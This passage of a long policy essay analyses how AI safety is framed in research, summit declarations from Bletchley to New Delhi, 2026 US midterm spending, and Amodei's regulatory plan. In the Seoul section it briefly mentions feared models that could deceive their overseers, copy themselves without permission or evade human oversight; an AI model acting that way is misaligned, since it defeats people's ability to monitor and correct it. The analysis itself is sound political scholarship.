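Mark and Morison give less reason to think that one story dominates. They examined policy documents from the United States, the EU and China, mainly from 2020 to early 2025, and focused on how governments use algorithms to make decisions. They drew on the political scientist Carol Bacchi's method of working back from a proposed solution to the problem it implies. American policymakers worried about falling behind in innovation, Europeans about a lack of trust, and the Chinese government about stability. From 2024, though, all three began to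 loosen regulation in favor of innovation. Mark and Morison chose the documents for their prominence, so they may have missed quieter disagreements within each government.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main studies. The last column is an interpretation, since none of these researchers set out to measure depoliticization.

| Study | Material | Method | Closest concept |
|---|---|---|---|
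| Ulnicane and colleagues | 49 policy documents from before ChatGPT | Analysis of policy frames | Politicization, through promises of public engagement |
| Ulnicane | G7 process, OECD reports and UK summit | Analysis of frames, judged by Responsible Innovation | Technocracy |
| Cheung | British AI policy after ChatGPT | Analysis of the role of ideas | Securitization |
| Powell and McKelvey | Their experience in Britain and Canada | Critical reflection | Exclusion from debate |
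| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Three manifestos | Close reading with four sets of questions | Discursive depoliticization |
| Qiu and Cheng | 47 mostly international documents | Word counts and close reading | Securitization and consensus |
| Mark and Morison | American, European and Chinese policy documents | Bacchi's analysis of problems | Return of decisions to the private sphere |
| De and colleagues | 75 documents from three AI companies | Critical discourse analysis | Private control of a public question |

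The studies agree most about international and corporate documents from the years just after ChatGPT. These documents discuss risk at length but are vague about who would answer for harm or how the public would decide anything. Ulnicane, Qiu and Cheng, and De and colleagues used different methods, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, many of these researchers started from theories critical of technocracy or corporate power and went looking for both, so the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

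The studies disagree most clearly about whether safety has become the dominant concern. Qiu and Cheng's documents, which run only to 2024, suggest that it has, while Mark and Morison find governments moving toward innovation from 2024 onward. Both can be right, because diplomats may still sign declarations about safety after their governments have started to relax the rules at home. But the consensus Qiu and Cheng describe had weakened by the time they published in April 2026, since the Trump administration had dropped "safety" even from the name of its testing center.

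None of these results directly measures depoliticization, because a text can focus on risk and still be political. If a legislator writes that Parliament should decide whether the danger of superintelligence justifies a ban, a coder would record a focus on risk, although the legislator is asking for the kind of public choice that critics say is missing. A minister who writes only about the good purposes AI could serve, and adds that the country has no alternative, would score high on purpose but low on choice. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues did address depoliticization directly in their study of 31 texts, but they studied commentators on technology, not policy documents.

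### From the page to the public

Entman located frames in four places: the minds of a text's writers, the text itself, the minds of its readers, and the wider culture. A document study examines the text. Entman warned that finding a frame there does not guarantee that it influences what readers think, because they bring their own ideas.

Framing can strongly affect people's choices. In an experiment that Entman describes, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described one program as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same program as letting 400 people die, only 22% did. But each participant read only one description and chose immediately, whereas in a public debate an opponent can point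 out that saving 200 people means letting 400 die.

Most people also never read a G7 document, so its frame would have to reach them through politicians or journalists, who have frames of their own. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) found that journalists at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed the societal and economic impacts of generative AI. Two newspapers are a small part of the press, and societal impacts can include risks, but their coverage was still broader than the agenda Ulnicane found in the international initiatives.

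Even when officials and the public use the same language, it is hard to know who influenced whom. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, collected 300,000 words about AI from political leaders, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. He found that people mostly talked about AI as a journey, a race, a war or a building project, and he argues that the public keeps ending up with the industry's view of the world. The public may have picked up these metaphors from the industry, but people described progress as a journey long before AI companies existed.

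Entman called the frame in a news story "the imprint of power", because it records which interests competed to control the story. Similarly, a policy document is evidence about the people who wrote it. It can show whose concerns survived the drafting, but not that the other concerns are gone for good. British policymakers were not making policy on the environmental effects of AI when JUST AI was working on the subject. Powell and McKelvey report that policymakers have since taken it up, but still not the project's work on the right of disabled people to refuse AI.

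## How did the summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi frame the problem?

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments described the problem as dangerous capabilities in the most advanced AI models. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, they described it as unequal access to AI's benefits. The later declarations deal more with who gains from AI, but their signatories named no opponents and committed to very little. The sharpest disagreements came in open letters, speeches and refusals to sign.

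For the first two summits, the UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the Australian government published *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with a list of signatories, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration. Ulnicane's (2024) study of early initiatives on generative AI covered Bletchley but predates the Paris and New Delhi summits. The comparison below is therefore an interpretation of the texts, not the result of a coded study.

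| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | Severe risks, and a need for more innovation and inclusion | Inequality and "digital divides" | Unequal access to AI's benefits |
| Cause | Misuse, loss of control, and capabilities that are "not fully understood" | Models that could help people make weapons or could "evade human oversight" | Mostly unstated, apart from "market concentration" | High costs, missing skills and "structural barriers" |
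| Who should act | Governments together, and especially frontier developers | Governments, safety institutes and developers | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Governments and industry, voluntarily |
| Remedy | Shared evidence, testing and national "risk-based policies" | Safety science, shared tests and thresholds for severe risk | A platform for public interest AI, research on energy and jobs, and more dialogue | Shared tools, training and wider adoption |
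| The public's part | To have "trust and confidence" in AI | To learn about AI and use better public services | To benefit, and to take part through civil society and "social dialogue" at work | To gain skills, awareness and access |
| Who agreed | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, then ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China is on neither list | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; the US and Britain refused | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, Britain and China |

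### Bletchley and the frontier

The Bletchley declaration begins with AI's benefits. The governments called fairness, bias, privacy and accountability "critically important" and never used the word "existential". But their agenda for further work concerned "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. They worried most about what these models could do in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

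The governments traced these risks partly to ignorance, since nobody fully understood what the models could do. They therefore turned to science for the remedy, promising shared evidence, better tests and an international research network. Li's phrase "rendering technical" describes this reasoning well. The governments also mentioned "the acceleration of investment in technology", but only as a reason to hurry with the research. They did not suggest that anyone should invest more slowly or in something else.

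The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration left themselves free to adopt different policies, so they did not hand a decision to scientists as Gordon Brown had handed control of interest rates to the Bank of England. They wrote that nations, international bodies, companies, civil society and academia would need to work together. The list omits parliaments, workers and voters, and the declaration mentions the public mainly as people whose trust governments hope to win.

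### "Is that not existential for her?"

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations and individuals published an open letter to the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. They called the summit "a closed door event" that paid too much attention to remote risks, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). They wrote about people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, or whose postcode counts against them when they apply for a loan. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules.

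Amnesty International UK added that Sunak had promoted AI tools for catching benefit fraud only a week earlier. A government that uses AI on its own citizens has a reason to prefer a summit about other people's models, though this does not show that it was Sunak's motive.

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the discussion as "broad and inclusive". The discussion included China, Kenya and Brazil, but the government had invited very few British civil society groups.

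The letter asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm from AI. By Rancière's standard, making this demand may have been more political than having it met, because people without a recognized part in the summit were claiming to be the equals of those inside. With a seat, they would have become one more group of stakeholders for the organizers to consult.

Kamala Harris, then the US Vice President, made a similar objection, though she had been invited to the summit. She spoke at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day, and the White House published the speech as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Harris accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then described a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman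 whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. "Is that not existential for her?" she asked about the woman. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

In securitization theory, a speaker has to say whose survival is at stake. People who warn of extinction mean humanity's, and Harris added individuals, families and democracy. Her argument works well as a claim about who deserves attention. It works less well if it means that all these dangers need the same response, because extinction is irreversible and some of the other harms can be stopped, as when a court frees a wrongly imprisoned man.

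Harris, though, wanted Congress to pass laws and did not ask for emergency measures. She said that some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers when government oversight is weak. She also pointed out that commercial interests were deciding how to build and test models that could affect everyone. The governments at Bletchley were less direct about private power. Yet Harris also used the speech to announce the American AI Safety Institute, and so promoted the kind of technical testing that the declaration called for.

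### Thresholds promised in Seoul

Ministers in Seoul also wrote of "the full spectrum of AI risks", though the phrase is too common to show that they took it from Harris. They and their leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". These goals sometimes support each other, but a longer safety test can also delay a useful product. By calling the goals "interrelated", governments can endorse all three without saying which should take priority when they conflict.

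The ministers were more specific about the dangers than the Bletchley governments had been. They worried about models that could help terrorists and other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and about models that could deceive their overseers or copy themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

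The companies that made safety commitments in Seoul were to set their own limits. Thresholds agreed between governments would have given the public something official to dispute, but the Paris statement contains none. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there".

China, Brazil and Ireland took part at Bletchley but are missing from the ministers' statement in Seoul. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley, joined the Seoul statement.

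### Paris changes the subject

France and India chaired the Paris summit, and its statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The signatories wanted to reduce inequalities, help developing countries build their own AI, avoid market concentration and improve working conditions. They also discussed AI's energy use, which they said no previous summit had done.

The word "risk" had nearly disappeared from the summit declarations by the Paris summit. The Bletchley declaration uses "risk" or "risks" eighteen times, counting "risk-based". The Paris declaration uses the word once, about "information integrity", and the New Delhi declaration never uses it. The later texts are shorter, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. The themes of the later summits were already present at Bletchley, whose declaration also covers the digital divide and the needs of developing countries.

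Much of the preparation for the Paris summit was spent looking for agreement. A working group on AI governance met for seven months beforehand, with members from 29 states, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organizations. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it aimed "to identify points of consensus". EU governments approved the summit statement four days before the summit opened (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025), and delegates had little left to argue about in the text when they arrived.

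The organizers also let some outsiders sign. An early version of the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the European consumers' organization BEUC and the AI company Hugging Face alongside governments. This gave Bletchley's critics some of what they had wanted, but a text that consumer groups, companies and dozens of governments can all sign is unlikely to require much of any of them.

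For example, the signatories said in a sentence about helping innovation thrive that they wanted to avoid market concentration, but they did not say which companies had too much power or what a government should do about them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was blunter in remarks published by the United Nations, saying that AI's power "sits in the hands of a few", but he did not name them either.

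The signatories described questions about distribution, which are political on almost any definition, as common goals. Post-political theorists would recognize this way of handling a conflict. If a few companies control most of the computing power, sharing it more widely takes away some of their advantage, but the statement mentions only the people who would gain.

### Two refusals

US Vice President JD Vance voiced the disagreement that the statement left out, telling the summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In the speech, *Remarks* (Vance, 2025), he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and he attacked European laws on online content and privacy. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to sign the statement.

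Vance also told political leaders to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety regulation, because the rule might benefit the company more than the public. Vertesi and her colleagues have a similar suspicion about safety, although they want stronger antitrust enforcement and Vance wanted lighter regulation. But Vance said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

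Unlike the statement, Vance named opponents: European regulators, dominant companies and authoritarian governments. President Emmanuel Macron of France answered, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The two governments disagreed about who should control AI, so by Mouffe's test the summit was less post-political than its statement. But she wants adversaries to argue with each other under shared rules, and DW reports that Vance left before Macron gave his closing address. Macron also told the summit that he favored cutting red tape, so the two men were closer than their best-known lines suggest.

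Vance's speech also fits awkwardly into Hay's scheme. It made AI regulation a matter of open political conflict, but Vance wanted more of the decisions to stay in the private sphere, with companies. Even so, he promised American workers "a seat at the table" in all major federal policy decisions, the same thing British unions had wanted at Bletchley.

Britain's refusal is harder to interpret. The government said it agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little about national security. Law Gazette wrote that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", since Britain seemed to find the text too weak. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with. A trade body for AI businesses welcomed the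 decision because it hoped for a more pragmatic approach to the industry's energy needs.

The complaint about national security had some substance. According to a footnote in the Élysée's version, the statement covered only civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. The Bletchley governments had worked within the same limit and still addressed cyberattacks and biotechnology, so Britain could reasonably have expected more. But British ministers never explained what they would have added, which left their reason too vague to debate easily in public. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the decision five months later, Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated the original explanation almost word for word.

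The American government gave no official reason for refusing. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports speculation that the government disliked the language about diversity and inclusivity, and says that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye all attended Bletchley but are missing from the Canadian list, and the list does not show why.

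### A text that everyone could sign

The United States and Britain signed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Indian public radio reported 88 endorsements on 21 February and called them evidence of a "broad-based global consensus" (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The list later grew to 92.

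The New Delhi declaration asked little of its signatories. They used the word "voluntary" ten times, and six times they "take note" of a project, which acknowledges it without promising support. They wrote about security and trust but never used the word "safety". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Five months later, the UK AISI incident showed that the hazards were less theoretical than they had seemed.

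The signatories wrote that "the choices that we make today" would shape the world future generations inherit, which is close to Hay's definition of politics. But they called that world "AI-enabled", so people could choose what kind of AI to have but apparently not whether to have much of it.

They also wrote about "democratizing" AI, by which they meant making it cheaper and more widely available. Access matters a great deal to a country that cannot afford advanced chips, but it is different from democratic control. For example, a country could give every citizen a free AI model while a foreign company decides what the model refuses to do.

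The signatories of the New Delhi declaration attributed unequal access to expensive resources, poor connectivity and missing skills. They proposed training, shared tools and "playbooks", which are typical of what Ferguson called usable objects. They did not mention America's controls on chip exports to China, although Vance had openly promised in Paris to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". The American and Chinese governments both signed the declaration, which favored wider access. The omission recalls Ferguson's account of Lesotho, although this comparison is an inference.

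Many governments that had no part in the Bletchley summit helped to change the agenda of the later ones, and some of them may have seen frontier risk as a concern of countries that already had frontier companies. Deciding what counts as the problem is an important political power, and more countries shared it in New Delhi, so it would be unfair to call the later summits simply less political. Almost any declaration with 90 signatories would also look post-political by Mouffe's test, whatever its subject, because diplomats rarely name opponents in a text that those opponents have to sign.

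It is more useful to compare what people outside the summits can do with each declaration. The Bletchley and Seoul signatories set tasks for their next meetings, so critics could check whether they had finished them, as they could with the thresholds that were missing in Paris. A trade union could quote the Paris language on working conditions to any government that signed it. The New Delhi declaration offers the union little more than voluntary principles for reskilling, and it sets no date for another summit where the union could ask about them.

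## Can AI safety be depoliticized when parties and voters fight over it?

Nobody has managed to keep AI safety out of politics in the United States. Companies and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections to influence AI policy, and voters rejected data centers in nearly every ballot measure about them. This is strong evidence that AI is still debated democratically, but weaker evidence that the debate covers who should own the most capable systems and what those systems should be for.

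### Politicization, partisanship and salience

An issue is politicized when the public can choose what to do about it, partisan when parties take opposite sides, and salient when many people care about it. An issue can be any one of these without being the other two. A town council may vote on a parking rule that no party opposes and few residents notice. Parties may take opposite sides on an old court ruling that neither can overturn and most voters have never heard of. Many people may care about a hurricane that nobody can stop and that parties don't disagree about.

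Depoliticization is the opposite of politicization, not of partisan conflict. An issue that legislators still vote on has not been depoliticized just because the parties have stopped fighting over it. Parties can also fight over an issue without opening it to the public, if a company still makes the decision.

California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, was politicized but not very partisan. Democrats controlled both houses of the Legislature and the governorship, so the dispute was mostly among Democrats. The bill, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The state's Attorney General could have sued those who did not. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress, while Elon Musk supported it. The Legislature passed it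 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security".

### Staying out of party politics

Some people in the effective altruism movement want to keep AI safety from becoming a party issue. They fear that one American party could come to oppose safety measures on principle and undo them whenever it won. The fear is reasonable, since Trump revoked Biden's order on reporting safety tests the day he took office.

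The argument draws on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In what they call a closed policy subsystem, a few agencies, committees and interest groups handle an issue in technical terms and change policy gradually. In the "macropolitical arena", parties fight over the issue and policy can change suddenly. American gun control is the warning example. In 1977 members of the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship toward defending the right to bear arms. States later passed stronger, opposing laws, some allowing people to carry guns without a permit and others allowing courts to take guns from people they consider dangerous. But majorities in both parties still support some gun restrictions, so a party fight over AI might not end all safety measures.

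To avoid a similar fight, these effective altruists suggest describing AI safety in universal terms and, where possible, as a technical problem. They would stay on neutral terms with AI ethics, which many Americans associate with the left, and would avoid presenting regulation as a contest between socialism and capitalism or between Washington and Silicon Valley. They want experts with different politics to issue joint statements and brief both parties every year. Companies would report incidents to a confidential database like the one used in American aviation, and would work out standards with experts before the issue entered politics.

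They take encouragement from aviation safety, nuclear arms control, nuclear power and the protection of the ozone layer. Nuclear power is an odd choice, since protesters fought it for decades, but ozone is a better one. Scientists had clear evidence of damage, industry helped find a solution, and in 1988 the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut ozone-destroying chemicals, by 83 votes to 0. The treaty still politicized the issue, because governments took a decision away from chemical companies and senators voted on it in public. The ozone case therefore shows that an issue can be politicized without becoming partisan.

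Some of the proposals would do the same for AI. Settling standards before politicians get involved is depoliticization in Burnham's sense. But briefing both parties only reduces partisanship, and the effective altruists also favor a law requiring companies to report safety incidents to the government, which would give officials more to decide about. Whether expert forums would depoliticize AI depends on whether ordinary citizens take part and whether anyone can reopen their decisions.

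The advice to avoid arguing about capitalism is closest to what post-political theorists criticize. The effective altruists give it to prevent polarization, not to protect the companies. But people disagree about who should control a powerful technology partly because they have different interests, and advocates who avoid the subject for the sake of unity leave the existing owners in control.

### The case for a coalition

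Anton Leicht's *The New AI Policy Frontier* gives nearly the opposite advice. He thinks the first generation of safety advocates underestimated the interests opposed to them. They offered clever ways to control and align a few powerful systems, but companies wanted to release products quickly, governments wanted competitive industries, and customers did not want chatbots that kept refusing requests. Most of the advocates' policy attempts failed. He adds that rules about what a model may do cannot easily address lost jobs, unequal access to AI or people's loss of economic and political power.

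He is more hopeful about newer proposals to spread AI's benefits and strengthen people's say in institutions. He argues that supporters will need a coalition that works through parties and unions, and a messenger ordinary people trust. Too close an association with AI companies would make people suspect collusion.

Leicht does not ask advocates to join one party, so the coalition he wants could still be bipartisan. His disagreement with the effective altruists is about when to involve the public. They want experts to agree on as much as possible first, while Leicht thinks a policy without organized supporters will lose to the interests opposing it. The failed bills support his view, though it is hard to know whether a broader coalition would have saved them.

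AI safety was also less neutral than the effective altruists hoped. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, published in 2024, compares the term to "election integrity", which everyone supports but defines differently. Many on the right objected to guardrails that made models avoid offensive answers, and Musk led an effort to redefine safety as the removal of such limits. Advocates who worried about extinction had little to do with that dispute, but they used the same term for their own cause.

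### Two networks and one primary

By the 2026 midterm elections, two rival networks of super PACs were fighting over AI. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. The table combines figures from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

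| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, through a linked nonprofit that may not spend the money on elections; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
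| Party arms | One for each party | One for each party |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the networks spent $21.3 million on this race, about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

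Both networks had become more cautious by the autumn. In late October Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham then lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the AI and cryptocurrency industries' combined spending at $250 million and finds that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

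These results show that voters could resist the industry's money, but they are weak evidence of how much voters cared about safety rules. A candidate can lose for many reasons, and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) lists Trump, the cost of living and corruption among the campaign's other main issues.

### Safety and data centers

Before the elections, Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) based on votes and public statements. The parties' average scores were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

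Safety was therefore politicized in Congress without being very partisan. But close averages do not prove agreement, since two internally divided parties can have the same average. Roll Call also reported some cooperation in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about advanced AI.

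Data centers were politicized, partisan and salient. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. The ballot measures are better evidence of voters' views than the congressional races, because people were voting on data centers directly. Newsweek points out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters, but Republicans tended to favor data centers, so this means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were boosters too.

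The issue looks less partisan among voters than in Congress. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, too many to come from one party. The survey does not show that seven in ten want less AI, since people may oppose a power station nearby and still want electricity. The Future of Life Institute's poll, in which most Americans wanted to delay superintelligence, is more relevant to AI safety, though the institute campaigns for a ban.

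### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's statements that autumn did not fit a simple party line. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

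Trump's tone changed more than his policy. He admitted some of the danger he had previously denied, but still wanted companies to take most of the precautions themselves. His condition about China is the familiar argument about competition, though he used it to limit regulation rather than to present AI as inevitable. He was also willing to use government power without a new law, as in June, when his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

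Trump's party mostly followed him. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Republicans in Congress took little action on legal limits, while Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but any law would have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. If Democrats pass a bill and Trump vetoes it, safety could quickly become more partisan.

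### Amodei's plan

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including those they use only internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test and audit the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. A "speed limit" would slow the use of each new model to build the next one, and the government would restrict models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities.

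The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The difference shows why Amodei wants a law, because a company that waited 90 days alone would give its competitors a 90-day advantage.

Amodei's plan would let the government block a training run as well as a release. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this power as close to a license to train, and thinks it is the most far-reaching part of the plan and the part that received the least attention. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas.

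In Hay's terms, Congress would move the decision to train a model from the private sphere to the governmental one, then delegate much of it to an agency with technical staff, as Britain did with interest rates. The plan would politicize AI and then depoliticize part of it. The public would still have more control than it has now, because legislators could change the agency's instructions.

### "Regulatory capture"

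David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. He argued that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. Sacks added that businesses are building many small custom models, and that a system designed for companies with one main model would not work for them.

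The strength of this objection depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, and legislators could exempt small companies, as California did from the heaviest duties in SB 53. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. If a law covered those, Sacks's point about startups would be much stronger.

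In September, Sacks argued for product liability as an alternative way to discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Companies would still decide what to release, and courts would judge those decisions after somebody had been harmed. This could work well for a faulty medical chatbot, but no company could pay for the worst disasters that Amodei fears. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. They also disagree about how large the danger is. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

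Amodei has not won over many conservatives. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". That description is too sweeping if applied to the whole industry, because other AI leaders also called for limits that week. But in October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described those leaders as a growing political liability in Washington. As Leicht foresaw, people who distrust AI companies may distrust a safety law because an AI company proposed it.

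### Does the conflict refute the charge?

The conflict refutes the broadest version of the charge, that AI safety has been depoliticized in the societal sense. If it had been, candidates would not have campaigned on it and investors would not have spent millions of dollars to defeat one of them. Hardly anyone in this fight presents AI as fate. Amodei calls the size of the risks "something we could change with our actions". Sacks also thinks people have a choice, and wants them to choose lighter rules.

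The data center votes are even better evidence, because they went beyond how safe a system should be to whether companies could build part of the industry's infrastructure nearby at all. Voters mostly decided against it. This is very direct politicization, although a company that loses in one county can try another, and no ballot measure decided what the computers would be used for.

Formal decisions have changed less than the debate. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Some legislative work also took place in private. In October somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted and, in the words of its head of federal affairs, shared with "a small number of congressional offices". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*,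 attacked both the bill's terms and Anthropic's decision to circulate it. Companies outside AI also often draft bills for legislators, but the public could debate this one only because it was leaked.

### More safety or less

A critic who follows Mouffe could accept all this and still call the debate post-political, on the grounds that the parties argue over how much safety to require but not over who should own AI or what it should be for. The two networks of super PACs that voters heard from in the New York primary are good evidence for this view. One was funded by OpenAI's president and his allies, and the other was linked to Anthropic. They disagreed sharply about regulation, but neither campaigned to take control of AI away from its present owners.

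Amodei's essay also supports this reading. He says the question has always included how to build AI as well as whether to build it, and nearly all his proposals are about how. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves that judgment with the company unless the government intervenes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the September version on these grounds. Karpf agreed that competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public.

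But the agenda is wider than the critic suggests. Sacks's complaint about capture partly concerns which companies will dominate the market. In June Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger social safety net to deal with AI's economic effects, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These measures concern who gains from AI, but would not give the public a say in what the companies build.

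Even where the debate leaves out ownership, talk of safety may not be the reason. American parties seldom argue about who should own oil companies or car manufacturers either, and few people would blame safety engineering for that. To show that AI safety is responsible, a critic would need to find politicians who wanted to challenge the ownership of AI companies but settled for safety rules.

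## Is it always undemocratic to hand decisions to experts?

Handing decisions to experts is not always undemocratic. It can help a government keep a promise that voters support, as long as elected politicians choose the goal and can take the decision back. Delegation is much harder to defend when the experts also have to choose whose interests come first. Amodei's plan raises this question for AI, because it would let a government agency stop a company from training or releasing a model. Most arguments about delegation come from work on central banks, utilities and the European Union, so applying them to an AI agency is an inference.

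### A promise nobody believes

In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) thinks politicians now delegate mainly because they need people to believe their promises. With an election every few years, they have little reason to adopt policies whose benefits come later, and one legislature cannot bind the next. Majone accepts that politicians also delegate to avoid blame, which is close to Burnham's view. People often defend delegation on the grounds that experts know more than politicians, but he finds this explanation incomplete because politicians can hire experts and manage to write very detailed tax laws themselves.

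Suppose a government promises that no powerful AI model will go on sale until it passes a strict safety test. A company would have to spend $50 million on safeguards to be ready. If it does not prepare and the government enforces the rule, the delay will cost it $200 million. If p is the probability of enforcement, preparing is worthwhile when:

p × $200 million > $50 million

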